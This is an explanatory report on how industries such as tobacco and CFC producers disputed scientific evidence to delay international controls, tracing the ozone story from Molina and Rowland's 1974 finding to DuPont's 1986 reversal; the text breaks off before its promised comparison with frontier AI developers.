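# Industry campaigns that contested scientific evidence to delay international controls: CFCs, acid rain, climate and frontier AI

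## What it means to contest evidence against an international control

An international control is a treaty, protocol or other agreement that binds states to limit a product, an emission or an activity. Governments have agreed controls on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used in spray cans, refrigerators and foams; on sulphur dioxide, which comes largely from coal-fired power stations; and on the greenhouse gases that warm the climate. Each time, some of the companies that stood to lose from the control disputed the science behind it. They usually did so through a campaign, meaning organised and funded activity to influence a policy decision, and often through a trade association, which firms in an industry pay to represent them openly.

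Some companies later changed sides. DuPont, an American company and the largest producer of CFCs, opposed binding limits for years and then publicly supported them. A reversal is a public move like this from opposition to support. Leaving a lobby group does not count by itself, because a firm can resign and still oppose the control. These histories raise three questions: what delayed the agreements, why some firms changed position while others held out, and how the conduct of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, compares with that of the chemical, electricity and fossil fuel companies before them.

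### Ozone, acid rain and warming

In June 1974 Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, worked out what happens to CFCs after release. Almost nothing in the lower air reacts with them and they hardly dissolve in water, so they last, by the two chemists' estimate, for 40 to 150 years. That leaves time for them to drift up into the stratosphere, where, 20 to 40 kilometres above the ground, ultraviolet light splits off a chlorine atom. The chlorine then reacts with ozone, the three-atom form of oxygen that screens the ground from ultraviolet light:

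Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom is a catalyst. It enters the first reaction and is released by the second, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a stable compound such as hydrogen chloride. In 1974 nobody had measured any ozone loss. Molina and Rowland argued from laboratory reaction rates and a simple model of how gases mix upwards, and one of their inputs, the strength of ultraviolet light at 30 kilometres, was uncertain by a factor of two or three. They also pointed out that CFCs take years to rise, so any loss scientists observed would keep growing for some time. A government that waited for measured damage would therefore have more damage already on the way.

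Sulphur dioxide enters the air when people burn coal and oil that contain sulphur or smelt metal ores. Over hours or days it turns into sulphuric acid, which falls in rain and snow, sometimes hundreds of kilometres downwind and in another country. Pollution emitted in one country that does harm in another is called transboundary pollution. Soils rich in lime neutralise the acid, but thin soils over granite do not, so the lakes there lose their fish. Sweden brought the problem to the United Nations in 1972 with a case study of sulphur crossing borders. Courtney Riordan, a US Environmental Protection Agency scientist who took part in the talks with Canada, writes in *Acid Deposition* that by the late 1970s studies had located acid lakes in the north-eastern United States and south-eastern Canada, and had traced much of the acidity to heavy sulphur dioxide emissions from the American Midwest.

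Carbon dioxide lets sunlight through but absorbs some of the infrared radiation that the warmed ground gives off, and sends part of that energy back down. The surface warms until the planet again loses as much energy as it receives. John Tyndall measured the absorption in 1859, and Svante Arrhenius estimated in 1896 how much a doubling of the gas would warm the Earth, so the basic physics is older than any campaign about it. In the 1980s and 1990s, scientists were still working out how much warming to expect, how soon, and whether the human share already stood out from natural variation. On the last question, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses the research for governments, called human-caused change "discernible" in 1995 and "unequivocal" in 2021, as Kuh (2026) notes in *Law and Climate Disinformation*.

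### From a finding to a binding limit

International controls of this kind usually begin with a published finding. Governments then ask experts to assess what is known. Next, states agree on a framework convention, a treaty in which they promise to cooperate, share research and keep meeting, but accept few or no numerical limits. A protocol under the convention sets out who must cut what, from which baseline and by when. A state that signs the protocol is bound by its limits only after it ratifies, which in many countries requires the legislature's consent, and after enough states have ratified for the protocol to enter into force.

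| Step | Ozone | Sulphur in Europe | Climate | What a domestic industry can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding | Molina and Rowland, 1974 | Swedish case study, 1972 | Arrhenius, 1896 | Fund rival studies, withhold its own results, dispute the method |
| Expert assessment | United Nations committee, from 1977 | OECD measurement programme, 1972 to 1977 | First IPCC report, 1990 | Put forward experts, comment on drafts, attack the summary |
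| Framework convention | Vienna, 1985 | Geneva, 1979 | United Nations climate convention, 1992 | Press its government for general wording and more research |
| Binding protocol | Montreal, 1987 | Helsinki, 1985 | Kyoto, 1997 | Lobby over baselines, dates and exemptions |
| Entry into force | 1989 | 1987 | 2005 | Campaign against ratification at home |

A company has no vote at any of these steps. It works through its own government, and its influence depends on the country. To take effect, the Montreal Protocol needed ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption of the controlled substances in 1986. Kyoto needed 55 states, including industrialised countries responsible for 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States, with more than a third of those emissions, never ratified, and the protocol could not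 take effect until Russia did. A campaign in one large country can therefore delay an agreement among nearly all the others.

An industry can try to influence every step, but *The disinformation playbook*, a 2021 article on corporate interference in public health, explains that much of the effort goes into science because debating the science is a shortcut to debating the policy. If an industry can discredit the finding, it doesn't need to argue over baselines. Companies can also try to change the rules that decide which evidence counts. *The Science for Profit Model* (Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore, 2021) reviewed 68 works on corporate influence over science and found firms in several industries pressing for a higher standard of proof in regulation, and for compulsory business impact assessments that make officials rely on industry data. Such changes let firms delay future controls without disputing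 any results.

### Doubt, selection, falsehood and cost

Contesting evidence means publicly disputing findings that would justify a control, or funding and promoting work that disputes them. The definition covers both good and bad faith because people often use the same words in either case. "More research is needed" can express honest scientific doubt, but it can also accompany a selective use of true findings or a statement that the speaker has reason to think false. The phrase can also accompany an argument about cost or fairness, which does not contest evidence because it does not dispute the science.

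The dispute between American and Canadian experts over acid rain is a good example of honest doubt. In August 1980 their governments signed a memorandum to negotiate a treaty and set up joint work groups to prepare it. The groups agreed on the size of the emissions and the cost of the equipment to reduce them. They also agreed that sulphur from the air had acidified some lakes, but not on how many. Researchers had found fewer than 180 lakes in the north-eastern United States, and fewer than 100 in Canada, with an average pH below 5.0, and they had mostly sampled lakes they expected to be acidic. The Canadians wanted to extrapolate to all the lakes of the region because its soils and geology were broadly alike. The Americans refused because, they said, local smelters had affected many of the known acidic lakes and soils varied too much from one district to the next.

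They also objected to a proposed safe limit of 20 kilograms of sulphate per hectare per year, since some Scandinavian lakes had turned acid at 10. That objection could have supported a stricter limit as easily as a looser one, which is some evidence of good faith. Their doubt was narrow, they did not dispute the agreed findings, and they named the data they lacked. In 1984 the American research programme began a statistical survey of lakes to collect those data. Private letters that matched the public position would be better evidence, and Riordan, who was a party to the dispute, tells it from the American side. Good faith did not make the disagreement harmless. The talks broke down in 1982, and opponents of controls in Congress cited the same gaps in knowledge as a reason to wait.

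Selective use of true findings is harder to detect, because a fact-check may find nothing false. O'Connor and Freeborn's *Industrial Distraction* (2025) describes companies that fund and circulate research that is accurate, often of high quality, and still misleading on the point that matters. Sugar producers, for instance, supported scientists who already believed that dietary fat caused heart disease. According to an essay in Zócalo Public Square, the industry did not need to corrupt anyone, and the researchers could truthfully say that the money had not changed their views. Grant records reveal the selection by showing which scientists and questions got money and which did not. Comparing the studies a company circulates with the whole literature shows what it left out.

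American courts have developed a detailed test for statements that the speaker has reason to think false. In 1971 Joseph Cullman, the president of the cigarette maker Philip Morris, denied on television that smoking endangered pregnant women or their infants. The company's head of research had told him otherwise two years before. In *United States of America v. Philip Morris USA Inc* (2009), the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld a finding of fraud against the industry on evidence of this type. The judges held that a court may infer intent where company research establishes a fact, internal memoranda acknowledge it, and a senior official then publicly says the opposite. Reckless disregard for the truth is enough. But the judges looked for the state of mind of particular people, and they doubted that a court could establish a company's intent to deceive by combining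 what different employees knew.

Evidence of what a company knew has to come from inside it, in dated research reports, memoranda and testimony from former staff. The dates matter because a company may have been mistaken if it called a danger unproven before its scientists had studied it, but not if it repeated the claim after they had confirmed the danger. Kuh similarly distinguishes misinformation, which a speaker may spread by mistake, from disinformation, which the speaker knows to be incorrect. Arguments against a control are very often addressed to lawmakers, and American law protects attempts to persuade them. The D.C. Circuit held that this protection does not cover deliberate falsehood, although the trial court had left six instances of testimony to Congress out of its count.

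Arguments about cost or fairness can be checked more simply, by granting every scientific finding and seeing whether the argument still stands. When members of Congress from the Midwest said that new sulphur controls might cost as much as $4 billion a year for up to 20 years, their argument would have stood however many lakes had turned acid. Their claim that nobody knew how many lakes were at risk would not have survived this check, because it disputed the findings themselves. The same speaker can make both kinds of argument, so it is better to classify claims than people. Cost claims have their own evidence, such as engineers' estimates, the price of a substitute (a product or process that can replace the one under control), and eventually the actual cost. A firm can lie about these too. How much to pay to save a lake is, as Riordan insists, a political question that scientists cannot answer.

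An outsider who hasn't seen the documents can't reliably tell from tactics alone whether doubt is manufactured. *The science of spin* (Goldberg and Vandenberg, 2021) tried to make that possible by listing 28 tactics used in five cases: tobacco, coal, sugar, a pesticide maker, and a think tank and its associates who disputed climate science. All five used five of the tactics, which were attacking study designs, recruiting reputable supporters, misrepresenting data, using exaggerated language and influencing government. Goldberg and Vandenberg take that set as the strongest sign that doubt is manufactured. The list helps show where to look, but it can't establish that a dispute is dishonest. They picked cases already notorious for deception and did not test the list on an honest dispute, so nobody knows how often honest disputants would match it. Scientists often attack study designs in good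 faith, and Goldberg and Vandenberg concede that intent can't always be determined.

### The tobacco companies' method

Most histories of dishonest campaigns against scientific evidence start with cigarettes. PBS's *A Council of War* recounts how the heads of the main American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953, after studies had linked smoking to lung cancer, and hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. They agreed not to advertise any brand as less dangerous than the others, because that would have conceded that smoking was dangerous. On 4 January 1954 they published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement that ran in more than 400 newspapers, according to *TIRC Announced*, a note in the University of California's archive of industry documents. In it they claimed there was "no proof that cigarette smoking is one of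 the causes" of lung cancer and promised to fund research under a new Tobacco Industry Research Committee.

The companies only had to keep open the question of whether cigarettes were safe, not prove that they were. Paying for research helped, because a study in progress was a reason to wait. For more than forty years they maintained that the question was open, even as their own scientists came to accept that smoking causes disease. Liggett, one of the smaller manufacturers, eventually broke with the others, admitted that smoking causes cancer and is addictive, and cooperated with the government lawyers who were suing the rest.

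The cigarette companies did not invent all of this. Sugar producers had set up a research foundation in 1943, and *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* reports that the tobacco committee hired its first scientific director, Robert Hockett, in 1954. Hockett demonstrably carried the method from one industry to the other. Elsewhere, the record mostly shows only that industries used similar tactics. Legg and colleagues found the same five broad strategies in eight industries, from gambling to pharmaceuticals, but firms under similar pressure might well arrive at similar tactics without copying anyone.

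*Corporate Vectors of Chronic Disease* (Chartres, Apollonio, Bero and colleagues, 2026), the most recent survey, comes from a consortium at the University of California, San Francisco. It drew on an archive of more than 24 million documents from the tobacco, pharmaceutical, opioid, fossil fuel, food and chemical industries, and found that firms in all six used related methods to influence research, regulation and public opinion. One method was the front group, a body that poses as independent or as a citizens' movement but gets most of its money from an industry. The tobacco companies' lobby, for example, created a "Consumer Tax Alliance" to fight a cigarette tax. The archive grew largely out of lawsuits, whistleblowers and information requests, so it over-represents industries that had already been caught or sued and is a poor guide to how common such conduct is in business generally.

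The survey includes DuPont, but for PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals, rather than CFCs. Chartres and colleagues report that for more than 20 years DuPont and 3M suppressed internal studies of the harm done by PFAS. In 1961 a DuPont toxicologist advised handling the substances with "extreme care". In 1980 the two companies learned that two of eight DuPont employees who had been pregnant while working there had given birth to children with eye or facial defects, but DuPont told its staff that it knew of no evidence of harmful exposure. The tobacco judges looked for this kind of contradiction between a company's internal records and its statements. Whether DuPont's statements about CFCs also contradicted its internal knowledge depends on what its scientists knew about ozone, and when.

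## The CFC producers' campaign, 1974 to 1986

In 1972, two years before anyone claimed that CFCs were harmful, DuPont invited the world's other producers to a meeting on the ecology of fluorocarbons, the industry's term for CFCs and their close relatives. DuPont wrote in the invitation that nearly a billion pounds of fluorocarbons were escaping into the air each year, and that it would be prudent to find out how they affected plants and animals. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018), written by veterans of the ozone agreements, reports that 19 companies then formed a joint research panel.

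By early 1974, scientists paid by the CFC industry had concluded that ultraviolet light would break CFCs apart at high altitude, and that the freed chlorine would turn into chloride and return harmlessly to the oceans. Richard Ward, a DuPont chemist, described this conclusion to a cosmetics trade audience in *The Future of Fluorocarbons, Status Report* (1976). The scientists were right about the first and last steps but had missed that chlorine destroys ozone in between, as Molina and Rowland reported in June 1974.

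DuPont, which sold CFCs as Freon, had the most to lose. In the mid-1970s it owned more than half of American CFC capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, according to *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997), a history written with the help of company officials.

### The 1975 pledge

On 30 June 1975, DuPont ran an advertisement covering almost a full page of *The New York Times*. Lubkin (1975), in *Fluorocarbons and the stratosphere*, an article for *Physics Today*, quoted the main passage that October. DuPont wrote that if "reputable evidence" showed that some fluorocarbons caused a health hazard by depleting ozone, "we are prepared to stop production of the offending compounds". But it argued for waiting, saying that no experiment had shown that Freon had depleted the ozone layer and that, even if the hypothesis was valid, nothing significant would happen in the three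 years needed to get definitive information.

Sources word DuPont's pledge differently. Maxwell and Briscoe quote a promise to stop if "credible research" showed a significant threat "to health or the environment", and cite Lubkin's article, but those words are not in it. The advertisement mentions only health. DuPont did not say in either version who would judge the evidence or how much ozone loss would be enough, so it kept that decision for itself.

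The industry's statement that nobody had detected any ozone loss was true, but it was very weak evidence against the theory. Modellers calculated that CFCs had so far destroyed at most 2 per cent of the ozone. Ozone over the middle latitudes varies by about 10 per cent from day to day in winter and by 25 per cent between seasons, so a loss of the predicted size would have been undetectable even if Molina and Rowland were right.

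Campaign groups have attributed harsher words to DuPont. A Greenpeace sheet, *Du Pont*, says the chairman called the ozone theory "a load of rubbish" in a trade magazine of July 1975. *The man who helped alert the world to a looming disaster*, published by the campaign group EIA, gives the phrase as "pure science fiction" and attributes it to an unnamed senior official. Neither version appears in Lubkin's article or in Maxwell and Briscoe's history, though Greenpeace's quotation from the June advertisement matches Lubkin's word for word. Until someone finds the magazine page, it is safer to judge DuPont by its advertisements and by speeches like Ward's. The EIA also quotes a line from a 1975 DuPont advertisement that fits the rest of the campaign: "Before a valuable industry is hypothesized out of existence, more facts are needed."

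The personal attacks seem to have come mainly from the companies that filled and sold spray cans. Andersen and colleagues write that the aerosol industry blacklisted and disparaged scientists, and that its trade paper, *Aerosol Age*, suggested that Rowland and Molina were Soviet agents. They also say that industry worked behind the scenes to discourage federal funding of ozone research likely to produce evidence against CFCs. For this claim they rely on earlier histories, and they don't name the firms involved.

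### Three years of research, and what would happen after them

The producers ran their research through the Manufacturing Chemists Association, the chemical industry's trade association, under a panel headed by Frank Bower of DuPont. Lubkin reported that the panel would commit $1 million to $1.2 million by the end of 1975 and slightly more in each of the next two years. Ward put the three-year total at over $5 million, and Maxwell and Briscoe put it at $3 million to $5 million. The federal government spent $14.2 million on the same question in fiscal year 1975 alone.

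The money went to academic investigators, mostly for relevant work. The US National Academy of Sciences had convened a panel of chemists that listed the measurements it needed most. One of its priorities was chlorine monoxide (ClO), which had to be present in the stratosphere if Molina and Rowland's theory was right. The industry panel funded a search for ClO with microwave instruments, a device to measure it in flight through the stratosphere, and new measurements of reaction rates. A company that wanted only to keep the question open would probably not have chosen these projects, because any of them could have produced evidence against it. The CFC programme compares well in this respect with the sugar industry's grants, which went to scientists who already held views that suited the industry.

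Alongside the research, the producers asked Congress and the agencies to hold off for two or three years. Ward argued that if the government waited until 1978 to decide, the extra ozone loss from all the world's CFCs would peak at 0.5 per cent in the mid-1980s, and the ozone would then recover. The extra loss from American spray cans alone would be just over 0.1 per cent, which he compared to moving eight miles south, since ozone thins naturally towards the equator. He called the effect insignificant.

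An eight-mile move would matter little to one person, but the ozone loss would have affected the whole population. Molina and Rowland had warned that a 10 per cent loss could cause as many as 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States. By crude proportional scaling, Ward's 0.1 per cent loss could cause as many as 800 a year at the peak. Some people argued that natural swings in ozone made small changes unimportant. Richard Garwin, an IBM physicist quoted by Lubkin, replied that people still try to prevent car accidents, though these cause only a small percentage of deaths.

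Even so, Ward's argument for a short wait was respectable, and the government's timetable was close to his. The Ford administration's official position was research before regulation (Lambright 2005, *NASA and the Environment*). In June 1975 a federal task force had called CFCs a "legitimate cause for concern" and suggested that restrictions could take effect by January 1978 if the National Academy confirmed its assessment. That date was a few months before DuPont's three years would have ended.

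The task force and the producers disagreed mainly over what should happen if the science was still unsettled when the time ran out. The task force wanted restrictions unless new evidence removed the cause for concern. The producers opposed restrictions without a finding of probable harm, a rule that would have protected CFCs for as long as the doubt lasted. Ward called this the "positive burden of proof" and told his audience that the industry supported a clause to that effect in the Clean Air Act amendments then before Congress. Legg and colleagues found that several industries pressed for a higher standard of proof in regulation, and this is an early case of that tactic.

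The producers also made an economic argument. A DuPont spokesman estimated that businesses directly connected with CFCs contributed more than $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed more than 200,000 people. The $8 billion covered far more than CFC manufacture, since Maxwell and Briscoe describe the chemicals themselves as a billion-dollar-a-year product. Lambright, writing thirty years later, nevertheless refers to "the $8 billion CFC industry". The figure was also a poor guide to the cost of the measure then under discussion, because legislators were proposing to remove CFCs from spray cans and their proposals did not cover refrigeration.

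### How the producers lost the spray can

Aerosol propellants accounted for half the output of the two main CFCs. The producers ran a well-financed public relations campaign to defend this market but lost the market within about three years.

Customers were the first to abandon the CFC producers. In June 1975 Johnson Wax, a large consumer products company, told national reporters at a press conference that it would stop using CFCs as propellants. Mennen and Gillette followed, and the firms that switched advertised against those that hadn't. Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that these decisions put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk.

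State legislatures added to the pressure. Legislators introduced bills in a dozen states, Oregon banned CFC sprays, and New York required warning labels. The producers opposed these laws, arguing that only the federal government had the technical resources for a sound assessment and that, if action was needed, it should be national or even international. In 1978 the Food and Drug Administration, the Consumer Product Safety Commission and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned all non-essential uses of CFCs in food, drug and cosmetic products. (Lambright credits Congress with the ban, but the agencies issued it.) Andersen and colleagues write that almost every American company had already switched to alternatives.

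Scientific doubt was useful against regulators, who needed a finding before acting and could expect a lawsuit afterwards. Shoppers could switch to a different deodorant at the same price without waiting for a finding. Deodorant makers had no stake in the propellant, and the alternatives cost so much less than CFCs that Mexico's aerosol industry later switched on its own initiative. None of this applied to refrigerators, in which the chemical is sealed out of sight and the compressor works only with a particular fluid.

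The episode weakened DuPont's business, and its managers believed that activists had distorted public perceptions and that regulators had acted on those perceptions instead of the facts. Factories built to supply the aerosol trade stood partly idle, so producers couldn't raise prices, which stayed flat in real terms for more than a decade. The American firms also lost an estimated 20 per cent of the world market, while ICI in Britain and Atochem in France kept selling CFCs for spray cans at home.

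### The Alliance

In 1979 the National Academy of Sciences raised its estimate of the eventual ozone loss to about 16 per cent. The EPA responded in 1980 by proposing to extend controls from spray cans to the other uses of CFCs, and eventually to ban them. It also formally found that CFCs leaking from refrigerators, air conditioners and other products endangered public health, according to *Clean Air Warrior*, an interview published by the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental law group that had campaigned against CFC sprays since the 1970s.

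DuPont and other major producers and users then organised the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy. Its successor, the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy (2007), describes it as a coalition of companies and trade associations organised in 1980. It was a trade association with CFCs in its title, not a front group, though Greenpeace considers the name misleading. The users had broken with the producers during the fight over spray cans, but the Alliance included makers of cooling equipment and foam, whose customers and employees depended on a product that nobody could replace by changing brands. In an interview published by the NRDC, an opponent describes the Alliance as trying to scare everyone whose job depended on air conditioning or aerosols. The Alliance was essentially making the $8 billion argument with more supporters.

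The Alliance also argued that the science was unproven, and its leaders appear to have believed this. Its director, Kevin Fay, said at a later congressional hearing that in 1980 they had expected rigorous analysis to disprove the theory eventually, according to the American Institute of Physics. He had accepted the theory by then, so he had some reason to make the earlier position sound honest, but his account fits the research the producers had paid for. They seem to have expected that research to support their position, whereas the cigarette companies paid for studies to keep a question open.

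The tobacco judges looked for a contradiction between what companies said publicly and what their scientists accepted privately. No such contradiction has come to light for CFC producers before 1986, and Maxwell and Briscoe describe none at DuPont. This absence is weaker evidence than it would be for Philip Morris, because no litigation on the scale of the tobacco cases opened DuPont's CFC files.

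### The quiet years, 1981 to 1985

The Alliance had hardly begun work when the estimates started to fall.

| Date | Estimate by | Eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Rowland, quoted by Lubkin | 7 to 13 per cent |
| 1979 | National Academy of Sciences | 16.5 per cent |
| October 1981 | Models surveyed by the industry panel | 5 to 7 per cent |
| 1982 and 1983 | National Academy of Sciences | 2 to 4 per cent |

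These losses assume many decades of steady emissions. The predictions fell because of new measurements of reaction rates, not public relations. Most of the chlorine in the stratosphere is in hydrogen chloride, where it does not destroy ozone unless a hydroxyl radical, a reactive fragment of a water molecule, frees it. Around 1980 chemists remeasured several reactions that use up hydroxyl and found them faster than they had thought. The models then had less hydroxyl in the lower stratosphere, so more of the chlorine stayed in hydrogen chloride.

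In October 1981 the producers' research panel took this news to a meeting of the UN committee on the ozone layer in Copenhagen. It submitted the Chemical Manufacturers Association's *The Chlorofluorocarbon Ozone Theory* (1981), much of which is a competent summary of the chemistry. The panel conceded that further changes "in either direction" could be expected, but ignored this in its policy conclusion. It argued that statisticians could now detect a change in ozone of 1 to 2 per cent over a decade, and that this "early warning system" allowed governments to put off regulation until the theory could support confident predictions or the instruments showed a significant fall.

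Six years earlier the producers had asked for three years, but now they set no date. They also ignored Molina and Rowland's warning against waiting for measured damage, which the National Academy's panel had repeated in July 1975.

The panel also made the measurements sound better than they were, writing in its summary that ozone had shown "slight increases" during the 1970s. The three statistical studies behind this, one of them DuPont's own, had found rises of 0.8, 1.7 and 1.0 per cent, with margins of error of 1.35, 2.0 and 1.2. Each margin was larger than the rise, so the data were consistent with no change or a small fall. The paper included these figures, but a delegate who read only the summary would have concluded that ozone was increasing. That same year instruments in Antarctica recorded a springtime loss of about 20 per cent, the largest on Earth, which the scientists there did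 not publish. The warning system the panel relied on had missed this loss, and the panel could not have known about it.

The Reagan administration did not want the wider controls that some EPA staff still favored, and the agency did not pursue its 1980 proposal. World production of CFCs stayed below its 1974 peak until 1983, so the problem did not appear to be growing. DuPont later gave this as one of its reasons for opposing regulation in those years.

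Maxwell and Briscoe conclude that by then an industry lobby "was no longer necessary to discourage further regulation". That seems right for the United States between 1981 and 1984. Public interest had faded once the spray cans were gone, estimates of ozone loss were falling without the industry's help, and the government did not want to act.

That verdict on the Alliance is too quick, though. When the producers and users founded it, the official estimate of ozone loss was 16 per cent and the EPA was proposing a ban, so they had good reason to organise. The EPA's finding of danger also survived the change of government, and in 1984 the NRDC went to court to make the agency act on it. Through those years the Alliance kept dozens of user industries in contact with the producers, which DuPont found very useful in 1986 when it needed to persuade them to accept limits. Nobody can say how the EPA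 would have behaved without a lobby, since there was no year without one.

### The substitutes that were and were not there

DuPont spent about $70 million on research into CFC substitutes in the second half of the 1970s, according to Falkner's *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (2005). Falkner takes the figure from the trade press of 1988 and 1989, when DuPont was keen to be known for this work. If the figure is anywhere near right, DuPont spent more than ten times as much on replacing CFCs as the whole industry had budgeted for research into whether they were dangerous.

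Ward explained in 1976 that hydroxyl in the lower air attacks compounds of the same family that contain hydrogen, destroying most of them before they can reach the stratosphere. DuPont had tried two of these, FC-22 and FC-142b, and had made all the major kinds of spray product with them, although FC-142b had a flammability problem. Ward nonetheless saw no good reason to move away from the existing propellants.

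DuPont summarized the search for substitutes in a 1979 report and, by its own account, published the findings in 1980. Descriptions of those findings differ. In its September 1986 position statement, DuPont said it had found a number of compounds that met the environmental criteria and had the right physical properties for some but not all uses. Maxwell and Briscoe, drawing on the company's view in the early 1980s, write that every candidate proved either too toxic or too costly. Richard Heckert, later DuPont's chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete because they were more expensive".

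All of these can be true at once because DuPont required a substitute to pass every test. Ward's list included toxicity, environmental advantage, performance, raw materials and economics. While CFCs were legal and cheap, a replacement that cost several times as much would fail on economics even if it worked well as a refrigerant. The company could therefore say accurately that it had no acceptable substitute, and a congressman or an official would naturally assume that the obstacle was chemical, when in many uses it was price.

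In 1986 DuPont said that, with the right incentives, it could have alternatives to CFCs on sale in volume in roughly five years. Maxwell and Briscoe report that this concession greatly strengthened the case for a phase-out. It could only have done so if people had previously believed that replacing CFCs would be much harder, though how many believed this is hard to establish.

By the time of that concession DuPont had stopped most of its work on substitutes. It withdrew funding in the early 1980s, when the estimates fell and regulation seemed less likely. The company blamed the market, with some justification, because no customer would pay more for a chemical that did the same job. The decision also protected the existing product. Without regulation nobody would buy substitutes, so nobody developed them, and the lack of substitutes then became an argument against regulation.

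### ICI, Atochem and the European Community

European producers had more reason to resist controls than DuPont did, because they still sold CFCs for spray cans. Only Sweden, the Netherlands and a few other countries had followed the American ban. Manufacturers elsewhere in Europe kept filling cans with CFCs, and much of the output that America had given up moved to them. Andersen and colleagues describe ICI as sceptical and obstructive even after governments had signed the Montreal Protocol. They add that Europe's aerosol companies denied that alternatives existed while the European sprays on sale in the United States contained no CFCs. That denial is closer to bad faith than anything in DuPont's record of the time, because the companies could see that their own industry was selling CFC-free sprays.

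In 1980 the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, told member states to allow no new production capacity for the two main CFCs and to cut their use in aerosols by 30 per cent from the 1976 level by the end of 1981. Under the capacity cap, any producer with idle plant could still raise its output for years.

The Community did not oppose a treaty either. According to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1981)734* (1981), its member states sponsored the decision of May 1981 by which the UN Environment Programme began work on an ozone convention. A convention that promised research and cooperation cost the producers nothing. The dispute began when governments discussed adding limits. In 1984 a group that had met in Toronto, including the United States, Canada and the Nordic countries, proposed a worldwide ban on CFC sprays, which was roughly what most of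 them had already done at home. The Community proposed a cap on production capacity, which it already had at home, so each proposal would have put the cost on the other side's industry.

Some of the friction in the negotiations had nothing to do with CFC producers. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1984)549* (1984) records "grave disagreement" with the Americans at the Vienna talks of January 1984, but the dispute seems to have been about whether the Community could join the treaty in its own right. UNEP's *Final Report of the Ad-Hoc Working Group of Legal and Technical Experts* (1985) shows that in January 1985 negotiators were still instructed to work on a "possible" protocol to control CFCs.

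The Vienna Convention of March 1985 set no limits on CFCs and mentioned them only in an annex, in a list of substances thought able to alter the ozone layer. When the American government sent the convention to the Senate, it called the treaty a possible framework for controls that "might in the future be considered necessary". The message is now in the Reagan Library.

The Community's decision-making gave a single reluctant government a great deal of power. According to Haas (1992) in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, a small committee of the past, present and future chairs of the environment ministers drafted the common position for the 1987 talks. When Britain was not among the three, the committee could support stricter controls. The draft then went to the full committee, which worked by consensus, so Britain could block it there. ICI therefore needed to persuade only one of the twelve governments.

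It is less clear how much the producers persuaded governments. The European Community's proposals were acceptable to its producers, which could reflect successful lobbying, but governments that wanted to protect exports and jobs might have proposed the same things without being lobbied. Britain's position fits either explanation.

When DuPont came out in support of international limits in September 1986, the Europeans did not immediately follow. They suspected that the Americans had made a breakthrough in substitutes and wanted a treaty to create a market for them. In January 1987 the European producers' technical committee reluctantly accepted a ceiling on world production, but one high enough to let output keep growing. Atochem opposed the treaty until the negotiations ended in September 1987.

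## Why DuPont changed its position, 1986 to 1988

DuPont changed its position in two steps. In September 1986 it came out in favour of an international limit on CFCs, and in March 1988 it announced that it would stop making them. Between these announcements, it objected to the cuts that governments were negotiating. Any explanation of the reversal also has to account for that resistance.

### The ozone hole and the review of June 1986

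In May 1985 scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that early-spring ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen about 40 per cent below its level in the 1960s. Models had predicted only a slow thinning over many decades. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator on the ozone treaty, recalled in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that satellites had missed the loss because their computers automatically rejected readings so far below the expected range.

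Scientists did not yet know whether chlorine or some natural process had caused the ozone hole, and most regarded it as an anomaly. But in the spring of 1986 environmental groups called for immediate cuts in CFCs, and Lee Thomas, the head of the EPA, declared that society could no longer risk experimenting with the atmosphere. EPA officials said publicly that only an immediate 85 per cent cut in production would stop chlorine from building up.

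DuPont had helped to set up the industry's system for reporting CFC production, and its scientists could see from the figures that growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the lost use in American spray cans. They expected production to keep growing by several per cent a year. In June 1986 Joseph Steed, the environmental manager of the Freon division, and Mack McFarland, an atmospheric scientist, modelled how that growth would affect the ozone layer. They used models and assumptions similar to those in the World Meteorological Organization's 1985 assessment, and Maxwell and Briscoe report that the two men found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Steed and McFarland concluded that production should not rise above its existing level, and senior management agreed.

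The main change was in the assumption about production. The low depletion estimates of the early 1980s had assumed steady emissions. At 3 per cent annual growth, emissions double in about 23 years and quadruple in about 47. DuPont wrote that all the models predicted significant depletion once emissions reached three to five times their then-current level.

The Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy announced in August 1986 that it could accept mild international controls. DuPont had worked to win over the user industries in the Alliance, and it waited for the Alliance's announcement before issuing its own position statement with a letter dated 26 September. Joseph Glas, director of the Freon division, signed the statement.

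For years DuPont had asked governments to wait for the science before imposing controls. Now it wrote that settling the science could take "decades" and that nobody could specify a safe rate of growth in emissions, so it would be "prudent" to limit them in the meantime.

DuPont's concession was narrow. The company named no figure for the limit, still saw no immediate hazard at current emissions, and cited measurements that showed no persistent change in total global ozone over 20 years. Its statement did not mention the Antarctic hole, which had been public knowledge for 16 months. The editor of *Environmental Conservation*, which printed the statement, added a footnote directing readers to an article by Rowland and a report on an American expedition to study the hole. However, a company spokesman gave the 40 per cent drop in ozone over the South Pole as one reason for the new position, according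 to Montague's newsletter item *DuPont Now Favors Controls on Chemicals Harming Earth's Ozone*.

### From a cap to a 50 per cent cut

DuPont had offered something close to a freeze, but the American government wanted much stricter limits. The EPA and environmental groups pressed for a complete phase-out within ten years, while DuPont officials preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years. By the end of April 1987, the negotiators in Geneva had a draft that combined an immediate freeze with scheduled reductions, as the White House's Council on Environmental Quality noted in *Discussion at today's Domestic Policy Council Meeting regarding Ozone* (1987).

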